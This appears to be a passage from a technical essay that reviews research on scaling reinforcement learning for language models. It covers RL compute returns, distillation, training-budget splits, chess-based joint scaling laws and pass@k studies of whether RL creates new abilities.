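Ord agreed and replied that longer episodes would increase the handicap. A chart in the R1 paper shows responses lengthening from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, which is roughly one more token per step. The total number of tokens then grows approximately as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps with slope b, its slope against the logarithm of compute is b/2. The reader added that,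 in general, when episode length grows as the kth power of the number of steps, the slope is divided by k + 1.

A factor of two is still less than the factor of three in Ord's claim, which compares a millionfold increase (six powers of ten) with a hundredfold one (two). The reader guessed that the true figure lies between 1.5 and 2. He added that the curve could also flatten because results become too predictable as accuracy nears 100%, or because the model overfits to the training tasks, but harder tasks and better data can counter both. Developers can also limit the length of episodes, although this will be hard if the skills they want to train require long ones.

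### Feedback that carries more than one bit

The bound of H(p) bits applies to a pass-or-fail result, and developers can design tasks that return more. The simplest way is to give partial credit. A score with m possible levels carries at most log₂ m bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten levels. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Rewarding individual steps adds more bits if something can judge the steps reliably, but DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to develop useful rewards of this kind for R1.

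Another model can score every single token. In on-policy distillation, a student model makes its own attempts, as in RL, and a stronger teacher model computes how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token is

r = log π_teacher(token | context) − log π_student(token | context)

and it is negative wherever the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student did. An episode of N tokens therefore returns N scores. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter base model 70 steps of RL on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute. They also cite figures from the Qwen team, which started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised it to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours,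 and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

These savings are large but much smaller than the increase in bits. An episode with thousands of tokens returns thousands of scores instead of one, but the number of steps fell only seven- to tenfold. *SRPO* (2026) likewise claims that the added density translates directly into efficiency, yet puts the saving at 10 to 100 times fewer steps.

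Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, found a likely reason. They took 64 attempts by a small model at one mathematics problem and trained it on the teacher's scores for only the first 128 tokens of each attempt, then the first 512, and so on up to 7,168. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 1,024 tokens, even though later tokens were useful on their own. Training only on tokens 3,073 to 4,096 shrank the gap between student and teacher by 92% on those tokens and by 54% to 67% on the three earlier blocks of the same size, which had received no training. The model evidently learns much the same thing from different parts of an attempt, so a count of scored tokens overstates how much it can learn from them.

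Token-level scoring also needs a teacher, and the 50- to 100-fold saving excludes the RL that produced the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that RL spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, and that copying a strategy takes little compute once a model has found it. A developer whose model is already the best available has no better model to copy. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a commentary on a research paper about the method's failures, describes token-level scoring as surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

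Written feedback can replace the stronger teacher. A program that fails its tests usually returns an error message, a line number and the input that broke it, but RL that rewards only the final result ignores this information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the feedback into the model's context and has the same model recompute the probability of every token in its failed attempt. The probability drops where the feedback exposes a mistake, and training moves the model towards the revised probabilities. On competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of DeepSeek's RL algorithm, and it matched that algorithm's final score with a quarter of the attempts. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) also reports that written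 critiques cut the steps to convergence by more than half.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested the method on science questions and tool use with no feedback beyond the score, showing the model one of its successful attempts when it reconsidered a failed one. Average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RL, although ordinary RL scored higher in biology with both models tested. Written feedback helped larger models more, which are better at recognising their own mistakes, so this remedy also depends on a strong base model.

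Even on programming problems that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, learning from error messages let the model find solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. With ordinary RL, a model learns nothing from such a problem until it first solves it.

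## Training curves: what more RL compute has bought

We need training curves to see how fast a real model improves as its developer adds RL compute, because counting bits gives little idea of this. Frontier companies have published very few such curves. OpenAI released charts with o1 and o3, and much of the public argument about the returns to RL stems from Ord's interpretation of them in *How well does RL scale*. Other researchers have since run controlled experiments with public designs, using models much smaller than OpenAI's. One experiment varies pretraining and RL together.

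### From OpenAI's charts to a factor of a million

The o1 chart has two panels that plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. One panel shows the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the other shows the compute the finished model used to answer questions. OpenAI first published the chart without numbers on the compute axes, and Ord inferred that each covered a factor of about 100. The November 2025 revision of his *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a labelled copy that confirms this. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

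From these four numbers Ord works up to a claim about the whole future of RL scaling, and each step needs a further assumption.

Each tenfold increase in compute added about 16 points for RL and 30 for inference, which Ord rounds to a ratio of one to two. At that ratio, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so if 100 times the inference compute takes a model from 20% to 80%, RL needs 10,000 times the compute. This assumes that the RL line stays straight well beyond the plotted range, although Ord takes it to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The rounding also matters, because at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute.

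The o3 chart supports the straight line over a longer range. It covers three tenfold increases in training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Over that range, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, or about 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Attributing this gain to compute assumes that o3's training differed from o1's mainly in amount. If OpenAI also had better tasks or a better algorithm by then, some of the gain came from those.

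Ord then checks the rule against finished models. If a tenfold increase in RL compute helps half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, it should match an increase in inference of about 3.2 times (√10). On OpenAI's charts, o3 does as well as o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 does as well as o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 had, though he notes that a further tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

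Ord's last step is to compare RL with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord cites two estimates, one from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and one from Epoch AI in 2023, that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. RL needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, so a jump the size of a GPT generation would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute. This assumes that an exchange rate from older and quite different systems holds for reasoning models, and that it can be multiplied by a ratio read off AIME charts. The result also spans six powers of ten of RL compute, while the longest chart covers four.

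Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would require replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the one that trained it, and would use five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL before cheap scaling ended. In the November version, he wrote that there might be "another jump or two" from a further 10- or 100-fold increase.

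Ord also argues that RL's main contribution has been to make longer reasoning useful. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which it was probably built from. The reasoning model was only slightly better when both used the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from reasoning for about 30 times as long, and users pay for that extra reasoning on every task.

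### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) grants a good deal of this. For tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens, it agrees that more inference is often a better purchase than more RL. But it finds the evidence on RL too thin for strong conclusions, since Ord read the slopes off a few points and outsiders don't know the details behind them. (The labelled chart answers one of its complaints, that the axes had no numbers.)

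The more important objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI points to an open study in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer training recipe as with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. It also says OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when RL was a small part of the cost. Ord's conclusion is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope enters as an exponent. If RL's slope doubled, it would match inference's, and the increase in RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump would drop from 1,000,000-fold to 1,000-fold.

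Epoch AI also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls overall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate large ones may look better on benchmarks than they are. The inference that RL calls for therefore soon gets cheaper, but RL itself doesn't become more productive.

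In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader asked whether the purely pretrained version of Grok 4 could match the released model if xAI gave it 100 times the inference compute. Ord's exchange rate, taken literally, implies that it could, since Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as its earliest versions. The reader argued that performance eventually stops improving with more inference, and that RL raises the level at which it stops. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but said his claim concerns who pays for that reasoning and when.

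In that discussion, Ord also estimated RL's share of the gain at 20%. By his figures, the best plan increases RL by half as many powers of ten as inference, and each one adds half as much, so RL contributes a quarter as much as inference. He leaves out pretraining and attributes all the gains from longer reasoning to inference, even though the model can use the extra length only because of RL.

Vladimir Nesov took up the comparison with pretraining. Whether RL needs three powers of ten for each one of pretraining or only 1.5 to 2, he argued, there is a best mix of the two stages for any given budget. A simple model shows what the mix would be. Suppose a score S depends on pretraining compute P and RL compute R as

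S = p log₁₀ P + r log₁₀ R + constant

Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P adds p to capability, and each tenfold increase in RL compute R adds r. An extra FLOP then adds an amount proportional to p/P in pretraining and r/R in RL. These are equal at the best split, so RL's share of the compute is r/(p + r). If RL compute must grow by k powers of ten to match the gain from one power of ten in pretraining, then r = p/k and RL's share is 1/(k + 1).

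| Powers of ten of RL that match one of pretraining | RL increase that matches 100 times the pretraining | RL's best share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000× | 25% |
| 2 | 10,000× | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1,000× | 40% |

Even Ord's factor of a million implies that a developer should give RL a quarter of its training compute. RL would also supply a quarter of the next gain, because if the whole budget grows tenfold at this split, the score rises by p + r points, of which r come from RL. Ord's figure is an argument against scaling RL alone, which no developer has to do.

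In this model, the best share of compute for RL is the same at every budget. Nesov expected it to shift towards one stage or the other if their usefulness scales differently, which requires at least one of the lines to bend. He also thought a single score leaves out the main reason to spend on RL, which is that some skills may be learnable only by practice in RL environments. Even if 5% were the best share for abilities that can be learned in either stage, 70% of the compute might still go to RL.

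### ScaleRL: a ceiling and a speed

The newer recipe that Epoch AI mentions is ScaleRL, which comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Most of the team worked at Meta, and their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of them they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the pass rate R after C units of compute with an S-shaped curve:

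R − R₀ = (A − R₀) · 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. ScaleRL's B was about 2. With that value, the model has made 20% of its gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

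Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 and found that the rest of the run followed it closely. The method also worked on a larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4 that combines 16 expert networks, when they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. Based on three repeated runs, they estimated the error on the curve's ceiling at about two percentage points. These forecasts extend to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, which is enough to help a developer abandon bad runs early, but Ord's argument requires extrapolating much further.

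This curve is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charts. When B is 2, going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes four times the compute, whereas Ord's figure for going from 20% to 80% on AIME is 10,000 times. The gap could arise because the first measure is a share of the gain available in a particular run and the second is a raw score, but the likelier explanation is that the formula describes a fixed model on fixed training data. A model that has been through the same 53,000 problems many times has little left to learn from them. A company can keep adding harder problems, and a chart of its progress would then join the steep parts of several S-curves into one longer, flatter curve. Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a commentary on the study, similarly describes the usual RL curve as a quick rise followed by slow saturation, with the last few percentage points taking ten or a hundred times more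 samples.

The choices that raise the ceiling are therefore more interesting than those that only change how fast a run approaches it. Changing the loss function raised it considerably. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, presumably because rounding errors had made the copy of the model that generates attempts compute different probabilities from the copy being trained. Larger batches and longer reasoning (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early training but raised the ceiling. The larger Llama model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one, and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how fast runs approached the ceiling.

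The distinction between choices that raise the ceiling and choices that improve efficiency is less clear than it appears in the paper's summary. When the team reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. The precision fix that had added nine points to the earlier recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL, though it still helped the larger one. Several of the improvements seem to repair the same weakness, so one can't add up their separate effects.

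Still, both results bear on Ord's claim. Part of the seemingly poor return on RL compute comes from a poor training recipe, as Epoch AI suspected. A better starting model also raised the performance ceiling, which more RL on the same problems could not do.

### How to divide an RL budget

A developer with a fixed RL budget also has to decide how many attempts to make at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the effect of that choice in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They counted compute in attempts:

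C = (problems per batch) × (attempts per problem) × (number of updates)

More attempts per problem make each update more reliable but leave compute for fewer updates. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, runs with few attempts improved quickly and then stalled, while runs with more attempts kept improving. At the largest budgets, 512 attempts worked best, and increasing the number to 2,048 did not improve results further.

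On the hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best average score came from smaller groups of attempts than on the easy set, even though larger groups are more likely to include a success. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 8 includes a success 8% of the time and a group of 128 does so 72% of the time. Larger groups did help the model solve at least some problems it had never solved. But very large groups used most of their compute on problems the model kept failing, which left less for updates on problems it could learn to solve.

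Cheng and colleagues found that training on many problems at once creates interference. By the end of the run, the model almost never solved some easy problems, because updates that helped with other problems had made it worse at these. Making more attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly, but the number of distinct problems limited how many attempts were useful. With 6,000 problems, the score kept rising up to 512 attempts per problem, but with 500 problems it peaked at 256, and at 512 the model overfitted.

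Khatri and colleagues found in their ScaleRL experiments that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, which seems to contradict this. But they varied it only from 8 to 32, with the total number of attempts per batch fixed, and said that larger batches might show clearer differences. Together, the two studies suggest that a run will plateau earlier than necessary if its number of attempts per problem was chosen for a small compute budget. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that more RL won't improve the model, unless the developer has also increased the number of attempts and the supply of problems.

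### RL scaling without pretraining

All of these models were pretrained. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind used RL to train small networks from scratch on two video games, so their results show how RL scales without pretraining. In Starpilot the agent flies a spaceship, and in Craftax it gathers materials, fights and explores dungeons.

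They found that the average game score was a poor guide to progress. Rewards come in lumps, and a law fitted to scores from small runs badly mispredicted the scores of larger ones. They instead compared every pair of agents on the same game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and computed Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rate players. Elo rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. In both games, this means an agent beats one trained with a tenth of its compute on about 80% of levels.

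The team fitted the lines on budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested them at 10 and 100 times that amount. At 100 times, both predictions were about 80 Elo points too high. That is a modest error for such a long extrapolation, but it may mean the lines were beginning to bend. The largest Craftax agent played 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion and reached 54.0% of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result.

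So RL can keep improving a model steadily as compute grows by several powers of ten, at least where a game can supply unlimited fresh practice. Whether the improvement looks steady also depends on the measure. AIME accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually even if the model keeps improving.

Zheng and colleagues doubt, however, that a single scaling law holds for every RL environment. In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at three times that compute, and better again at 10¹⁵. They attribute this to agents first learning to fight, which was easier, and then largely giving it up as they learned to reach the dungeon, which gave more reward. Swapping one skill for another takes less capacity than keeping both, so the smaller network, which could play more frames for the same compute, briefly had the advantage. This doesn't happen in pretraining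 on a fixed body of text, because the model must keep predicting all of it.

### Varying pretraining and RL together

ScaleRL and IsoCompute start from base models that are already trained, and the game agents have no base model. Khatri and colleagues called scaling laws that include pretraining compute a natural next step, and Shen and colleagues produced one from experiments in chess. Chess suits this purpose because a model with a few million parameters can learn something useful about it, which makes dozens of complete training runs practical. A program can also check every move.

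The base models learned from up to 54 billion tokens of chess games people played on Lichess in 2022, with each move written as four tokens. Fine-tuning then taught them to reason by listing possible continuations of the game and choosing one, without using any words. During RL, the model played one side of a puzzle against scripted replies.

For each of four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, the team took 8 to 11 checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and trained each one with RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They could then compare different splits between pretraining and RL for any total compute budget. At small budgets, stopping pretraining earlier to leave more compute for RL did not help, because RL improved weak base models only a little. At larger budgets, it did. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the compute in the best runs rose from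 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

The joint law combines the score a base model reaches after a reference amount of RL, which the team set at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the points added by each further tenfold increase in RL compute. In the fits, each tenfold increase in RL compute added roughly 1.7 percentage points more when the model had been pretrained on ten times as many tokens, and about one point more when the model was ten times larger.

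Differences between base models persisted through a long RL run, and pretraining loss predicted scores more closely afterward than before any RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and final score, ignoring its sign, was 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 after 10²⁰.

The fitted curves make it possible to fill in, with numbers from an experiment, the kind of table that shows why RL's share of the gain is ambiguous. These are scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty for two bases, one with a pretraining loss of 0.55 and one with 0.50:

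| | Before RL | After 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.55 | 6.3% | 14.2% |
| Loss of 0.50 | 10.4% | 24.2% |

RL adds 7.9 points to the weaker base and 13.8 to the stronger one. It therefore accounts for 44% of the total improvement, from 6.3% to 24.2%, if its gain is measured on the weaker base, and 77% if measured on the stronger one. These numbers come from smoothed fits, and the fit for scores before RL is fairly loose. They are also for runs that use more RL compute than the 6.5×10¹⁹ FLOP of the largest pretraining run, yet a slightly better base still accounts for a large part of the result.

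To find the best split, Shen and colleagues used the law to score hypothetical training plans at 260 budgets, trying about 400 ways of dividing each budget between the stages. The 20% share for 50 million parameters and the 28% share for 680 million each apply at the budget where a model of that size first became the best choice, so RL's best share rises with the budget. By the argument used above for Nesov's best mix, RL's share of the next small gain would be about the same as its share of the budget. These shares are fairly close to the 25% that Ord's exponent implies. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because one figure comes from chess puzzles and the other from mathematics competitions and board games.

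The share rises because each further tenfold increase in pretraining data removes less of the remaining loss but makes RL more productive. A linear model with separate terms for pretraining and RL captures neither effect, so it predicts a constant share.

The best share of compute to give RL also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. These figures are for pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For models larger than 20 million parameters, RL did little to improve pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, and sometimes slightly lowered it. More pretraining was often a better use of the compute. A user who can check answers easily, and so can make use of many attempts, would want a smaller share of the compute to go to RL.

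The law may also explain why the gains from post-training levelled off in earlier multi-stage experiments as developers added compute to both stages. Shen and colleagues point out that if the pretraining loss predicts the final score, diminishing returns in the loss will appear as diminishing returns after RL, even if the two stages don't conflict.

### From chess to frontier models

The best share rose by eight percentage points as the models grew about 14-fold. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach about 50% for a model with a trillion parameters, but there are several reasons not to trust this estimate.

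The law is a straight-line approximation to part of an S-curve, and it includes no ceiling on what RL can achieve. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show their ceilings. The fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. A larger model presumably has a ceiling too, and as it gets close, more RL will improve it less than the law predicts.

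The law predicts the largest models in its own range least accurately. When the researchers left out all runs of one size and predicted them from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 for the largest. Only that last test resembles predicting a frontier model, since it extrapolates to a larger size, and the increase is little more than threefold. The highest budget they considered, 10²¹ FLOP, is about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier training run. The law also doesn't pin down the best share precisely at any one budget, because the predicted score barely changes over a fairly wide range of splits, although the whole range moves upward as the budget grows.

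The benefit of more pretraining data shrinks faster in chess than in language. In the chess fits, ten times as much data removed 79% of the loss due to limited data. With the exponent earlier researchers found for language, it would remove only 48%. Pretraining on text therefore keeps helping for longer, which by itself would make RL's best share rise more slowly than it did in chess. Chess also has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, every puzzle has a single correct answer, and a model needs no knowledge of the world to find it.

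The same pattern appeared in Shen and colleagues' experiment on mathematical text, which gives some support to a narrower point. They compared 14 checkpoints, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, but used only one model size and did not work out a best split, so the evidence for the rising share comes only from chess.

The chess study counts FLOP, but a company pays for chip time, and RL gets fewer FLOP out of each chip-hour. If the slopes stay the same, RL's best share of the chip-hours is roughly the same as its best share of the FLOP in the study, but those hours produce a much smaller share of the FLOP. At the efficiency R1-Zero seems to have had, 28% of the hours would be about 5% of the FLOP.

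Finally, the chess models never ran short of human games. But Nesov expects natural text to run out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining, while RL can probably keep using more compute. A developer that had run out of text would give RL a larger share of its compute than the law recommends, even if the returns were poor, because it would have little else to use it for.

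## Experiments on whether RL adds abilities or selects existing ones

Training curves show that RL raises scores, but not where the improvement comes from. RL may only select among existing abilities, making the base model's rare good solutions common. Or it may add abilities, so that the trained model can do things the base model couldn't do in any realistic number of attempts. If RL only selects, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and further progress has to come from better pretraining. RL that adds abilities could keep doing so for as long as developers can supply suitable tasks.

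### Pass@k as a test

Researchers usually test this by giving each model many attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. At k = 1 it measures how reliable the model is. At k = 256 it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

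Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After RL, it solves seven of the problems in 60% of attempts and the other three in only 0.01%. Pass@1 has risen to 42%, while pass@256 has fallen to 71%. The trained model is much better with a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it will usually solve fewer of the ten problems.

### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

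Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions that other groups had trained by RL. They used six mathematics benchmarks and ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

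They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

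The base version of another RL-trained model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

Random guessing could produce some of this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, and judged that the base model had reasoned correctly at least once in five of the six clear cases. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

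Another part of their argument is weaker. They measured how probable the RL-trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were under the base model, and concluded that the base model could already have written them. But their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4%. A solution could therefore depend on a step the base model would almost never generate and still have an ordinary perplexity.

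The decline in pass@256 also depends on the training method. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. The more consistent result is that pass@1 more than doubled with every algorithm while pass@256 hardly changed, which looks like selection. RL that only selected could still improve the model a great deal, because even the best algorithm's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

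### What a falling pass@256 can hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard RL would lower pass@256 even if it also taught the model something new. RL often samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around one in eight, which puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the kinds of solution it already favours, which can make the model lose rare successes on other problems.

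They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The run by Yue and colleagues followed the same pattern. On the test problems, about 15 of the 18 points gained in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and more than four-fifths of the loss in pass@256 came later.

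Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Chance would cause some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Better evidence comes from their experiment of training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. All eight attempts at each problem scored −1, so the model learned only by making its failed attempts less likely.

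They turned this into a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems. On AIME 2025, it raised the base model's pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, lowered it to 46.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the method solved three more than the base model and GRPO solved two fewer. On three larger benchmarks, the method stayed within half a point of the base model. The results are therefore stronger evidence that RL needn't narrow the range of problems a model can solve than that RL can greatly expand it.

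The losses seem to come mostly from borderline problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that RL can reinforce a wrong approach to these problems before the model produces one of its rare correct attempts. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues likewise found that on hard puzzles RL sometimes reinforced correct moves the model had almost never chosen, and sometimes wrong ones.

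### Skills built from other skills

*ProRL* (May 2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others, was an early reply to Yue and colleagues. According to the summary by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* claims that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. But when a model has been pretrained on a vast body of text, it is hard to know whether an ability is new or was just rare before RL.

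Other researchers have therefore used artificial tasks, in which they control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model several functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats it, the model first learns each function separately, and RL then rewards it for correctly predicting g(f(x)). After RL, the model could combine functions in ways it hadn't seen, including more than two at once. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

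The RL tasks have to require combining skills, though. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. This probably explains an apparently contrary result from *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical generalisation. After RL, its models did well on separate skills, often exceeding 69% accuracy, but mostly failed at problems that needed two skills together. The training set deliberately excluded such problems, so the models were never rewarded for combining skills. *OMEGA* also found accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy, which is harder to explain this way.

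*Composition-RL* (2026) obtained similar benefits with ordinary mathematics problems by joining them so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Training on pairs improved results on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 40% with RL on the original problems to 69% with RL on the joined problems for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

RL-trained models learn some combinations of skills more easily than others. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL-trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and could build expressions with structures they hadn't seen. The models mastered expressions that split the work evenly between two parts earlier than they mastered long, lopsided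 ones, and they remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe provide the most detailed evidence that RL builds procedures. They pretrained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar whose rules replace a letter with a short string or turn the string back into the letter. The pretraining data showed only one rule at a time. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

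On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. The RL-trained model eventually solved problems at those levels with only 16 attempts, by combining rules into single steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step. It began using such merged steps more often after about 5,000 iterations of RL, and used them more than single rules after about 12,500.

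Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved performance faster than RL at first, then stalled. The reward checked the format and the final letter but not whether each step was legal, so fine-tuning could teach the model illegal steps from attempts that counted as successful. RL also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures.

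Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the token limit, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits with 16 attempts each, while the model before RL rarely solved any with 1,024. The RL-trained model also correctly applied, on seven of nine circuits, a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and the training tasks had never required.

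The token limit matters a great deal here. Before RL, the Qwen model solved 39 of 40 circuits that could be simplified one gate at a time within the limit. With a longer limit, it might have solved many of the harder ones the same way. RL gave it shorter procedures for work it could already partly do. Pretraining supplied more than the individual rules, since merged steps hardly developed when the grammar's pretraining data contained about as many shrinking steps but fewer in succession.

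### Backtracking, and knowing when to use it

Backtracking and self-checking are the best-known behaviors of reasoning models, and base models already show them. Yue and colleagues cite three earlier studies that traced such behavior to base models. They also print an example from Qwen2.5-7B, with no RL, on an AIME problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and starts again. Its second attempt ends in a false equation, so it tries a third approach and reaches the right answer, 73.

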